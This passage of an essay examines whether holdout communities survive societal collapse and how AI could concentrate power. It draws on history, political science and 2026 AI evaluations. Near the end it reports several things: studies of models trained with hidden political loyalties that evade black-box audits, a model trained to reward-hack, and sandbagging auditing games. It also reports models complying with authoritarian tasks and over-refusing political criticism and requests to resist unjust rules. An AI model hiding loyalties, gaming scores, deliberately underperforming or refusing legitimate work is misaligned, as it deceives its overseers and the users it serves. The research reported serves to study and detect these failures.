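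In the rest of society, AI use varies by country and by how it is measured. In an Israeli survey from May 2026, 88 per cent of the public used ChatGPT, as did 82 per cent of people aged 55 and over, but daily use had fallen, according to CTech. In North Carolina, a Microsoft report found that 42.7 per cent of working-age people use AI in Watauga County, which has a university, but only 13.5 per cent do in Clay County. Microsoft estimated these shares from activity on devices, according to NewsBreak's *Ashe County divided on Big Tech’s growing influence*.

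Surveys can count someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe once, while Microsoft's method may miss people whose devices the company cannot observe, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Together they suggest that nearly everyone uses AI in some places, while still only a minority does in others. Neither set separates people who have refused AI from people who have had no use for it.

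The universal-adoption argument is about groups. Nearly every country has some people who use AI, and so do the strictest religious communities whose members have talked to reporters. But if Yoder is right, at least 19 out of 20 Amish people in Holmes County have never tried it. A community can have a few users without having built its work and schooling around AI. Using a chatbot in 2026 also does not by itself lead to collapse. It would matter more if the Amish came to rely on AI for decisions they could no longer make themselves, but nothing reported from Holmes County is close to that.

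### How much depends on the host society

The Amish also lived in Europe, where they died out as a separate people. Many emigrated, and those who stayed were scattered and gradually merged with their neighbours. Their last congregation, at Ixheim in Germany, joined the Mennonites in 1937. The families who had gone to North America found cheap land where they could settle close together, and governments mostly left them alone. Even there, most gradually joined Mennonite churches during the nineteenth century. The Old Order communities that researchers study today are the ones that lasted, so studying only them makes refusing technology look easier than it was.

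Tolerating a small group also places little burden on the majority. About one in 800 Americans is Amish, and most people would not notice if all of them stopped paying Social Security. Haredim are about one in seven Israelis. For decades most Haredi men avoided conscription by studying in yeshivas, but as their numbers grew, families whose sons had to serve became more resentful. In June 2024 Israel's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state had no legal basis for exempting them. A holdout group that keeps doubling will eventually meet similar opposition unless it gives up some of the exemptions that helped it grow.

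The Haredi case also shows that a group's size can give it political power. Haredi parties have sat in many Israeli governments and secured money for their schools and yeshivas. They can bargain because they have many voters and because coalition partners need those votes, whereas the Amish rarely vote. Votes and coalition partners would count for little under rule by a small group.

The Amish have selectively refused technology for more than a century, but they have done so within a rich society that buys their goods and respects their exemptions. If robots built houses more cheaply than Amish crews, some customers might still pay extra for Amish work, as they do now for Amish quilts. Those customers would need an income, and the crews would still need roads to reach them.

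## The historical record of collapse and abandoned technologies

Historians have studied several cases in which a minority lived through the collapse of the majority's society. The Amish and the Haredim can't show what happens then, because they live beside functioning societies. Historians have also studied states that gave up a useful technology, which is refusal on a much larger scale than a church district's.

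### How complete past collapses were

Three of the best-known collapses differ in speed and depth, but each left working societies nearby.

| Collapse | How long it took | What people lost | What survived nearby | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Bronze Age, eastern Mediterranean, from about 1200 BC | About 50 years | Palaces, much long-distance trade, writing in Greece | Egypt, Assyria, the Phoenician ports | Greeks wrote again after about 400 years |
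| Western Roman Empire, 5th century AD | Several generations | A single state, most large towns, mass-produced goods | The eastern empire, the Church | Potters in Britain went without the wheel for about 300 years |
| Classic Maya, southern lowlands, about 750–950 AD | Up to 200 years | Royal courts, dated monuments, most city dwellers | Northern cities, farming villages, writing | The great southern cities never refilled |

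People lost a skill when the institution that supported it disappeared. In Bronze Age Greece only palace clerks wrote, mainly to keep accounts, and nobody needed clerks after the palaces burned. The Greeks later adapted their alphabet from the Phoenicians, who had kept trading. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins traced the Roman decline through ordinary objects such as roof tiles, cooking pots and small change. Britain declined the most, probably because its potters had depended on distant customers and on the Roman army, which left. Latin survived because priests and monks still used it.

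These neighbours had not abstained from anything. Egypt had palaces, chariots and foreign trade like the kingdoms that fell. It survived partly because the Nile fed it and its army beat off the raiders. The cases therefore support the hope that survivors can help others recover, but they provide little evidence about whether abstaining makes a society more likely to survive.

### Two theories of collapse

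In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, canals and rules, and that these additions bring smaller and smaller benefits. In a kingdom where each official eats a tonne of grain a year, the first 100 officials might organise irrigation and add 1,000 tonnes to the harvest, the next 100 might add 200 tonnes, and a third 100 only 50. The last group eats more than it adds, but is hard to dismiss because each post once met a real need. Plunder paid for Rome's early conquests. Later emperors had long borders to defend and little left to plunder, so they cut the silver in their coins from nearly pure to a few per cent by about AD 270. Peasants who got little for their taxes had less reason to defend the state, and its collapse left some of them better off economically.

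In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, blames inequality for the collapse of societies. He calls a society a "Goliath" when a few people control everyone else's labour and energy, ultimately by force. Such societies grow where rulers can seize stored grain, keep the best weapons for themselves and stop people from leaving. As the elite takes more, its members fight over the proceeds and ordinary people get poorer, until the state falls to a drought or invasion it would once have survived. Kemp adds that many people were better off after a collapse. Skeletons suggest, for example, that people in Europe grew taller after Rome fell.

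The fall of Rome fits both theories, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. They differ over a fair society whose running costs keep rising, which Tainter would expect to weaken and Kemp would expect to last longer. Scholars have also offered many other explanations for the fall of Rome, of which Alexander Demandt counted 210 in 1984.

Tainter and Kemp largely agree about a world with one connected economy. Tainter pointed out that a failing state with strong neighbours does not collapse, because a rival takes it over or an ally props it up. He concluded that modern states could only collapse together. Kemp sees today's world as a single global Goliath and thinks its fall would be far worse than Rome's, because most people can no longer grow their own food and several states have nuclear weapons. If they are right, the next collapse might leave no intact society from which survivors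 could relearn lost skills, as the Greeks relearned writing from the Phoenicians.

Tainter's and Kemp's theories would lead to different expectations about transformative AI. If AI made administration and research much cheaper, added complexity might again bring enough benefit to be worthwhile, which would postpone collapse on Tainter's account. Kemp's theory implies that the same AI would make society more fragile if its profits and power went to a small group.

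### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The Romans and the Maya did not set out to ruin themselves. In 1856 and 1857, most of the Xhosa people of southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because a prophet told them to. This is one of the closest historical examples of nearly a whole society adopting a ruinous practice.

The Xhosa were already in serious trouble before the cattle-killing. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) describes how Britain took their land in a series of wars and, in 1847, annexed about half of what remained. In the war of 1850–53, British troops burned crops and seized herds. Then lungsickness, a cattle disease that had arrived on a Dutch ship in 1853, killed perhaps 100,000 animals. Nobody could cure it or predict where it would appear next. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. Meanwhile, a new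 governor, Sir George Grey, was putting British magistrates over the chiefs.

In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse, who lived just outside the annexed territory, reported that two men long dead had spoken to her. She said they had told people to kill all their cattle, stop sowing, dig new grain pits and give up witchcraft. They promised that the dead would then rise and healthy cattle would replace the sick ones. At least five prophets had made similar promises the year before. Her uncle Mhlakaza took the message to the chiefs, and the Xhosa king, Sarhili, ordered his people to obey.

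The instructions to kill their cattle seemed reasonable to many Xhosa who heard them. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) explains that the Xhosa commonly saw sickness in a herd as a sign that its owners had done wrong. Sacrifice was a familiar remedy, and some farmers were already slaughtering animals before the disease could take them. Missionaries had introduced the idea that the dead would rise.

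Nongqawuse first promised that the dead would rise in August 1856, but they did not rise then or on later dates up to May 1857. She and Mhlakaza blamed the people who had refused to kill their cattle, saying the new cattle could not appear until all the old ones were dead. Each failure therefore turned believers against their neighbours instead of against the prophecy, because they believed that a farmer who kept even one cow was condemning the whole nation to hunger.

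According to Peires, about 400,000 cattle died and about 40,000 people starved. At least another 40,000 left home to look for food. The Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) puts the number of cattle at 300,000 to 400,000.

The usual figure for participation is 85 per cent of adult men, but nobody counted believers directly. Peires compared how many men lived in the seven worst-affected chiefdoms in January and December 1857, found that about 17 per cent had stayed, and treated most of those who had gone as believers. Some of them may have been refusers whose neighbours drove them out. He also left out the chiefdoms where refugees gathered, several of which had chiefs who opposed the killing. The figure therefore describes the centre of the movement better than the Xhosa as a whole. It also doesn't measure how many cattle were killed.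 Witnesses quoted in *An Economic History of the Ciskei, 1848-1900* (Lewis, 1984) thought that Sarhili's people, who lived east of the annexed territory, had killed only about half their herds.

### Who refused, and what happened to them

Only one Xhosa chiefdom, Anta's, completely refused to kill its cattle, and lungsickness never reached its herds. But disease doesn't explain every decision. The Mfengu, allies of the colony who lived among and around the Xhosa, lost 90 per cent or more of their cattle in places, yet nearly all of them refused. Religion and hostility to Britain don't fully explain the split either, since some refusers had fought the British a few years earlier and some believed firmly in other prophets. Women mostly supported the movement, and some left husbands who kept ploughing.

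The Xhosa called believers *amathamba*, "soft", a compliment to people who put the common good before their own wishes. The refusers were *amagogotya*, "hard" or stingy. Peires found that men who had done well out of trade formed the core of the refusers. One of their leaders, Soga, paid his neighbours for their work and sold them corn, though by custom a rich man was supposed to share it. Amish people can refuse a technology because they put the community first, but among the Xhosa that same loyalty drew people into the killing, and those who resisted were often the least dependent on their neighbours.

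Many who doubted the prophecy eventually obeyed it. Seven of the ten great councillors of Mhala, a chief who believed in it, slaughtered their cattle. Lewis describes Genqa, who had 600 cattle and little faith in the prophecy. Under pressure from his wife, the king's sister, he killed all but 20 milking cows. These could not feed his large family, and he fled.

People who refused to kill their cattle still had food, which made them targets. In one family the grown sons drove out their father and his cattle because he would not kill the animals. A group of refusers took shelter at a colonial post, but Colonel Maclean, the senior British official in the territory, suspected a trick and ordered them out. After the prophecy failed in February 1857, hungry believers began to raid. Phatho's son Dilima set out with 40 mounted men and 200 on foot to look for cattle, and Soga's younger brother died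 defending the family herd. In April about 1,500 people under headmen who had refused to kill their cattle moved to a settlers' camp for safety.

Some refusers did well in the end. The colony hired several as headmen and policemen, and others bought ploughs and wagons. They kept their lives and some of their wealth, but they lived under foreign rule in a country that had lost most of its independence.

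### What colonial rule contributed

Grey used the famine to conquer the Xhosa. According to South African History Online's *Cattle Killing Movement*, he told his magistrates not to protect Xhosa who had refused to kill their cattle, suppressed a private relief committee and had officials feed only people who agreed to work. Peires counts 29,142 Xhosa who had registered for labour in the Cape Colony by the end of 1857. Courts sent chiefs to prison, in two cases after Grey had objected to a verdict of not guilty. In March 1858 colonial police drove Sarhili from his country, and a few months later the government proclaimed 200 farms of 1,500 acres each for European settlers on land taken from two chiefs who had believed the prophecy. One magistrate even proposed moving Kama, a Christian chief who had refused to take part in the killing from the start, to make room for settlers.

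Grey claimed that the chiefs had organised the killing to force their people into war. Peires rejects this, as do Bradford and Qotole in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)*, which translates an 1888 rebuttal by the Xhosa historian William Gqoba. Gqoba objected that a people preparing for war would have made weapons. Bradford and Qotole disagree with Peires about the causes, because Gqoba and the men who debated his account hardly mentioned lungsickness and gave far more weight to fear of malicious poison. Historians also disagree about how much Mhlakaza mattered. Peires identified him as Wilhelm Goliat, a former servant of an archdeacon, which would help explain the Christian ideas in the prophecy. Davies (2007), in *Raising the dead*, calls the identification a "delusion".

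The story is still politically useful. *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life* (Kros, 2022) reports that in 2021 a South African minister compared opponents of Shell's search for oil off the Eastern Cape to the people who had killed their cattle. The cattle-killing was a case of mass adoption, but the minister used it to attack people who wanted to refuse the oil search.

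### What the case means for holdouts

The Xhosa cattle-killing counts against the argument that a destructive practice must be adopted by everyone to bring down a society. Perhaps one man in seven refused to kill his cattle in the worst-affected districts, and the kingdom still broke up. The believers killed their own cattle, but the harm spread to others once the believers were hungry and armed. The neighbouring colony then took advantage of everyone's weakness.

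Kulveit and colleagues claim that a ruinous belief used to be limited because it ruined the people who held it. The cattle-killing fits this claim better over a wider area and a longer time. The Mfengu, who had not killed their cattle, later received much of Sarhili's land. The Mpondo king, Faku, had forbidden the killing, and his country still had food. Belief in the prophecy lost most of its force within two years, though Lewis found revivals as late as 1860. The Xhosa are now one of the largest peoples in South Africa.

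The chiefdoms were also far from independent. The same disease, lost war and king's orders affected nearly all of them, and a chief's refusal did not bind his people. In Kama's district, 76 homesteads kept their cattle and went on farming, while at least 77 followed his nephew and killed theirs. Anyone who counted the chiefdoms as independent would therefore have greatly overestimated the chance that several would stay out.

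### Japan's guns and China's fleets

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then deliberately went back to the sword. From 1607 the Tokugawa shoguns, who were military rulers, required gunmakers to have a licence and approved few orders apart from their own. Perrin thought that the samurai, a large warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman. Japan was also an island that no neighbour was likely to invade.

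Critics such as the historian Conrad Totman replied that peace explains most of the change. After the shogun's armies put down a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries, so lords had little reason to buy new guns, though they kept their old ones. David Howell showed in a 2009 article that farmers owned many guns and used them to keep boar and deer off their crops. In some domains, villagers had more guns than the samurai did.

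Japan limited firearms and stopped improving them, but never abandoned them. The limits lasted because one government controlled the country and no foreign power threatened it. Both conditions ended after American warships arrived in 1853. Rival lords bought modern rifles from abroad, and in 1868 some of them overthrew the shogunate. A state that limited military AI could not expect to go two centuries without facing a stronger rival.

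Ming China gave up its long-distance naval expeditions. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven of them, some as far as East Africa. The first carried more than 27,000 men. The emperor who began the voyages died in 1424, and power shifted toward officials who resented their cost and the influence of the court eunuchs who ran them. The government had also reopened the Grand Canal, so it no longer needed to ship grain north by sea, and it was worried about the Mongols, who captured an emperor in 1449.

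The state stopped sending fleets, but Chinese merchants kept trading with South-East Asia in defiance of a ban on private voyages. Smuggling and piracy grew so troublesome that the government relaxed the ban in 1567. It was much harder for the government to keep up a ban on profitable trade than to stop paying for expensive fleets.

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond notes that one court could end ocean exploration for all of China, while Columbus could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned it down, because Europe had several courts. Political unity makes it easier to refuse a technology, but it also means that one bad decision affects everyone.

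### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. Many of them worked with complicated machines, so they did not object to machinery as such. Knitters in Nottinghamshire attacked frames used to make cheap, badly finished stockings, and Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, attacked machines that did the same work.

The law at first supported the croppers. A statute of 1551 banned gig mills, which raised the surface of the cloth, and workers petitioned Parliament to enforce it. Parliament instead suspended the old rules for the woollen trade and repealed them in 1809. When machine-breaking spread, Parliament made it punishable by death and sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

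The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that earlier rulers often blocked machines because they feared unrest. By 1812 British ministers were more afraid of falling behind foreign competitors, and manufacturers had more influence over them. The soldiers sent against machine-breakers in 1812 obeyed their orders, although the state still depended on ordinary people for its army and workforce.

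Luddites also lacked the economic independence that keeps an Amish settlement going. They owned little land and sold their labour to the employers who were installing the machines. A cropper could refuse to use a shearing frame, but he could not stop the mill from replacing him with one. Machine-breaking sometimes worked for a while. Farm labourers destroyed hundreds of threshing machines in 1830, and Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found in *Captain Swing* (1969) that many farmers were slow to bring them back. Labour was cheap enough that farmers lost little by waiting.

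### A modern ban with a large violation

Biological weapons are one of the few technologies that nearly every state has agreed to give up. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping such weapons, came into force in 1975. Most of its members appear to have kept to it.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the programme only in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors to check for violations, and a vaccine plant uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant. States that had really given up their biological weapons were still exposed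 to Soviet ones.

The ban on biological weapons has also lasted because most governments give up very little by keeping it. Armies cannot aim a germ reliably, it may infect their own side, and states with nuclear weapons already had a way to deter attack. Companies and governments would give up much more under a ban on AI, because it is useful to them every day. Inspection would also be harder than it is for biological weapons, because the same data centre can run a hospital's software and train a forbidden model.

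### How far the cases can be stretched

Historians have no complete list of societies that fell or technologies that states refused. If a state gave up a weapon and was conquered the next year, the sources may record only the conquest, while Japan's long peace made its restraint famous. Counting the known cases would therefore give a poor estimate of how often refusal works.

Past collapses were also slower than an AI failure might be. The Xhosa killed their herds over 13 months, which was very fast compared with the other collapses, even though the news travelled by messenger. Doubters still had time to visit the prophet, go home and argue. A fault in an AI system shared by many countries could reach all of them in a day. Another difference is that in every case here, people in trouble could reach a working society on foot or by ship, where they could find food, paid work or, eventually,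 an alphabet.

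## Political data, experiments and recent events on concentrated power

Every ruler in the historical cases needed people to farm, fight and pay taxes. Oil states depend least on their citizens' work, because they can pay soldiers and officials with oil revenue. Political scientists have studied oil states, coups and police surveillance for decades. More recently, researchers have tested whether AI models would help someone take power.

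### Oil and democracy

In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, even after he allowed for income, religion and how democratic they had been before. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross suggested that a government with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, which gives people less reason to demand a say in government, and that it can also afford large security forces.

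Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries with each other can mislead. Suppose an oil exporter scores 2 out of 10 for democracy and its neighbour scores 8. If the exporter already scored 2 before drilling began, oil does not explain the gap. They therefore followed the same countries over time, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, to see whether each became less democratic as its oil income grew. In general, countries did not, and some of the tests even suggested that oil helped democracy.

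Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in 2014 and found a change around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves, and after that oil-rich autocracies were less likely than others to become democratic. Kevin Tsui's 2011 study of oil discoveries also supports Ross. Tsui estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points below its expected level of democracy after 30 years.

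Given the later studies, a harmful effect is more likely than not, at least where the state controls the income. That condition matters for AI because private companies collect most of the income from AI. A government that taxed or took over those companies would resemble an oil state after 1980, while one that left the profits with foreign owners would be more like an oil state before 1980, when oil did less political damage.

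Oil has done more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies. Norway, for example, remained a democracy after finding its large offshore fields in 1969. This gives more reason to worry about countries that are already autocratic when AI income arrives than about established democracies. But even the richest oil state needs soldiers and clerks, many of whom are citizens, so the data can't show what would happen if a ruler needed hardly anyone. Several Gulf monarchies also spend generously on their citizens, perhaps partly because their rulers still fear unrest.

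### Why coups succeed

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least a week. A success rate of about half is high given that plotters risk execution, but they choose when to act, and historians may never hear of plots abandoned early.

For *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh assembled data on 471 coup attempts worldwide and spent about 300 hours interviewing coup participants, mainly in Ghana. About two thirds of the attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded, compared with about two fifths of those led by middle-ranking officers and fewer than a third of those led by ordinary soldiers.

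Singh attributes the difference to what soldiers expect one another to do. Most want to avoid fighting their comrades and to be on the winning side, so each joins the side he thinks the others will join. Generals can more easily convince everyone that the outcome is settled because they can call meetings and give orders, while junior plotters have to seize a radio station and announce that they have already won.

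The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow failed even though the plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. They left Boris Yeltsin free to rally opposition, their nominal leader's hands shook at a televised press conference, and army units began to change sides.

In a more recent example, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 members had got into the building and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it gave credit to the citizens who had resisted and to the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots that obeyed the president would have carried out those orders in full.

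Singh's findings support the claim that human soldiers are a check on power. In his account, soldiers hold back mainly because they are unsure who will win, and few refuse on principle. A convincing lie can therefore change their minds. AI could make such lies easier to produce, but a plotter now has to control many more channels than a single radio station. Korean politicians, for example, broadcast from their own phones on their way to the vote. As long as armies remain human, easy communication makes some coups harder. None of the coups in either dataset relied on an automated army, so the success rates can't be used to estimate the chance of an AI-enabled coup.

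### Cameras and protest in China

Facial recognition already lets a few officials do work that once needed many informants. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts. Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their area.

Police buy the cameras where they expect trouble, so it is hard to tell whether the cameras then reduced protest. To get round this, the researchers compared how much good weather increased protest in different places, since more people protest on dry days than in heavy rain. The increase was smaller where police had bought more of the technology. The companies that won these contracts also later developed more software, including products for ordinary customers, which suggests that repression and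 the AI industry supported each other.

Counts of unrest come from news reports, and journalists may miss small protests or be unable to report them. Places that bought cameras may also have improved their policing in other ways. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite some of the heaviest surveillance in the world. Police later traced many of the protesters, but the government dropped most restrictions within weeks. Cameras seem to make protest rarer and more dangerous without stopping it entirely.

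Xu Xu's "To Repress or to Co-opt?" (2021) comes closer to the intelligence curse. Xu found that after Chinese counties introduced an earlier system of digital surveillance, they spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public services. Xu's explanation is that a government that can identify its opponents only has to deal with those few people, instead of keeping everyone fairly content. Public services suffered even though officials in those counties still needed workers and taxpayers, so a ruler who did not need people's labour might cut them further.

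Later work by Beraja and his co-authors found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition, particularly in years of unrest. The technology mostly strengthened the governments that bought it, so when a technology spreads to more countries, it can concentrate power within them.

### Whether AI models help people take power

Forethought's authors hope that AI systems will turn down orders that a decent official would refuse. Hall, a political scientist, tested five leading models on this in March 2026 in *The Dictatorship Eval*. Hall wrote 138 scenarios based on what authoritarian rulers have done, such as building a mass surveillance system or spreading disinformation.

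When a request made its purpose plain, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused mostly. Grok 4 complied with half of the requests, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. DeepSeek's model helped design a score that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests. But when the models had to infer the purpose from the material they were working on, all five complied almost every time, even though the purpose was fairly obvious. An official who divided an illegitimate project into routine tasks might therefore meet little resistance.

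Other AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judges. He also wrote the scenarios himself, so the percentages depend on his choice of examples. The differences between the models are probably too large for these weaknesses to explain.

Anthropic has since begun using the test to train and evaluate its models, according to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter. This may improve the models, but it makes their later scores less informative, because a model trained on the test may score better without behaving better in other situations. Hall therefore wants to write new scenarios and keep them secret. A later ranking covered 20 models. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a second-hand account, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91 per cent of the requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none.

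Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 offers some evidence against the same blog post's claim that models which resist dictators become too cautious to be useful. It reports that the model cooperated with misuse less than any other model the company tested, and was among the recent models least likely to refuse harmless requests. The company's audit covered about 3,200 simulated sessions and included a measure called "undermining liberal democracy". But Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and used its own models to conduct and grade this audit. It also warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

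*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that covers ordinary ambition as well as tyranny. It gave 24 models, half American and half Chinese, requests from people who wanted to change how much power they or others had. These requests mentioned no illegal or harmful methods. A separate set of requests shifted nobody's power but touched on other subjects that models tend to avoid.

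| Type of request | What would happen to power | Share turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining power | The user gains and nobody loses | 3.1% |
| Weakening someone | Another party loses and the user gains nothing | 14.5% |
| Taking power | The user gains what another party loses | 23.6% |
| Comparison set | Nobody's power changes | 20.3% |

All 24 models followed the same order for the three requests about power. They were also more cautious when more people stood to lose power, refusing 13.8 per cent of requests to take it from one person and 41.3 per cent of requests to take it from a whole society. In the comparison set, caution did not rise with the number of people involved, so the models were responding to something about power itself.

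These results are somewhat reassuring, since nobody had given the models a reason to suspect a crime. A request to take power from a society could come from an opposition party that wants to win an election, so helping isn't always wrong. But refusal rates ranged from about 1 per cent to about 35 per cent depending on the model, and someone who wants help can choose the most willing one. The tests covered only the first reply, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check of eight models, reasoning made them more willing to help.

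Martorell and colleagues also tested whether models favour a country. The models were more willing to help weaken a person or group on the American side than one on the Chinese side, but the rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. American and Chinese models both showed this tendency, which is some evidence that they do not openly favour the countries where they were made. On average, the models were more cautious when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This caution could slow a ruler who relied on AI officials, if those officials needed help from models he did not control.

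### Whom the models' caution protects

A model that refuses to help overthrow an elected government may also refuse to help people resist a dictator. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that safety-trained models routinely refuse requests to get round rules, including rules that are deeply unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. After a coup, such refusals would benefit the new rulers, because they would be making the rules.

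The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, compared how language models responded to requests for criticism of authorities in five countries that punish such criticism and five that do not. The Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* reports that models refused 34 per cent of the requests about restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about permissive ones. The requests came from an internet address in Australia, so the models were applying something like a foreign country's limits to a user outside it. The full report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), adds that companies and governments that build products on these models could unintentionally spread these limits.

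Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models with requests that were identical except for a few political details. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They were especially cautious about helping people organise, even for a peaceful demonstration in favour of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the pattern comes from regulation, training data or the companies' own choices. It also appeared in models that anyone can download, so some of these limits may affect users in other countries.

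*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models from eight providers using more than 2,100 real examples of authoritarian states trying to influence public opinion abroad. Most models assisted with such work at least some of the time, and some made the original claims more harmful. Together with the tests of political criticism, this suggests that current models can be more useful to an authoritarian government than to its opponents, although no study has compared the two directly with the same models and tasks.

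### Whether audits find hidden loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty could pass all these tests by behaving normally. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to favour one politician in certain situations and then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models. Auditors who did not know which politician to look for could hardly tell the altered models from ordinary ones. Detection stayed low even when they knew his or her name, though checking the training data worked better.

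In an earlier exercise with a different hidden aim, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on a wider range of hidden behaviours, since a tool that finds one may miss another.

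Neither result gives a detection rate for real systems. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise on models that deliberately do badly in tests, involved only ten models and one team of auditors, and states that such games cannot provide quantitative guarantees. A company hiding a loyalty in a leading model could also put far more effort into concealment than these researchers did. The experiments are still consistent with Forethought's view that an audit needs access to the training data, and they suggest that an inspector who is only allowed to chat with the finished model is a weak safeguard.

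Insiders may not need a model with a hidden loyalty. Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 5 mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which the company uses for testing. That version was still well short of being able to run an influence campaign by itself, but who can use such versions will matter more as models improve. Hall argues in Free Systems that the head of a leading laboratory or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's limits, so the restraint has to come from institutions.

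### Who controls the models, chips and money

Computing power is the most concentrated part of the AI industry. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 machines. Companies' share of the computing power in this data rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China about 15 per cent. The data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and secret systems are presumably missing.

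Chip production is concentrated at several stages, but in different countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI. Each has great power over its customers. But a group trying to rule the world would have to control or replace all three, so a chain of near-monopolies can still be an obstacle to it.

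Revenue also goes to a few companies. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. This makes the market about as concentrated as one split equally among 3.5 companies (1/Σs², where s is each company's share). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI had about half the market in 2023 and Anthropic only 12 per cent, so a leading position has not been secure so far.

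Use may be a little more spread out. Martorell and colleagues weighted their results by a month of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. One model accounted for 40 per cent of the weight. Across all 24 models, the weight was about as concentrated as if it had been split equally among 5.3 models. This measure leaves out apps such as ChatGPT, through which most people use AI.

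Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the strongest evidence for diffusion. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they were about a year behind the best closed models, and in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months. Epoch measured the gap differently each time, so it may have shrunk by less than this. A lag of a few months would prevent any company from keeping a given ability to itself for long. But it would do little to spread computing power, and no company checks how people use a downloaded model. Anyone with the model can also retrain it to be more compliant, so diffusion protects against a monopoly but weakens the safeguards tested in the experiments.

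Developers sometimes hold back a model because they think it is dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave it first to selected companies so that they could strengthen their defences. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a strongly critical essay, lists Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among them. Giving the model to defenders first matches Forethought's advice for such tools, but it left one private company to decide who would be protected.

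### Anthropic and the US government

On 27 February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a national security risk to the supply chain and barred it from government contracts. The company had refused to let the government use Claude for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order.

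The dispute is close to a real test of whether a supplier can restrain a government. Other suppliers quickly came forward. OpenAI reached an agreement with the defence department that it said also limited both uses, and xAI agreed to supply Grok for classified systems. Competition protects customers from a powerful company, but it also helps a government replace one that objects. If four possible suppliers each had an even chance of refusing an illegitimate request, and decided independently, the chance that at least one agreed would be about 94 per cent.

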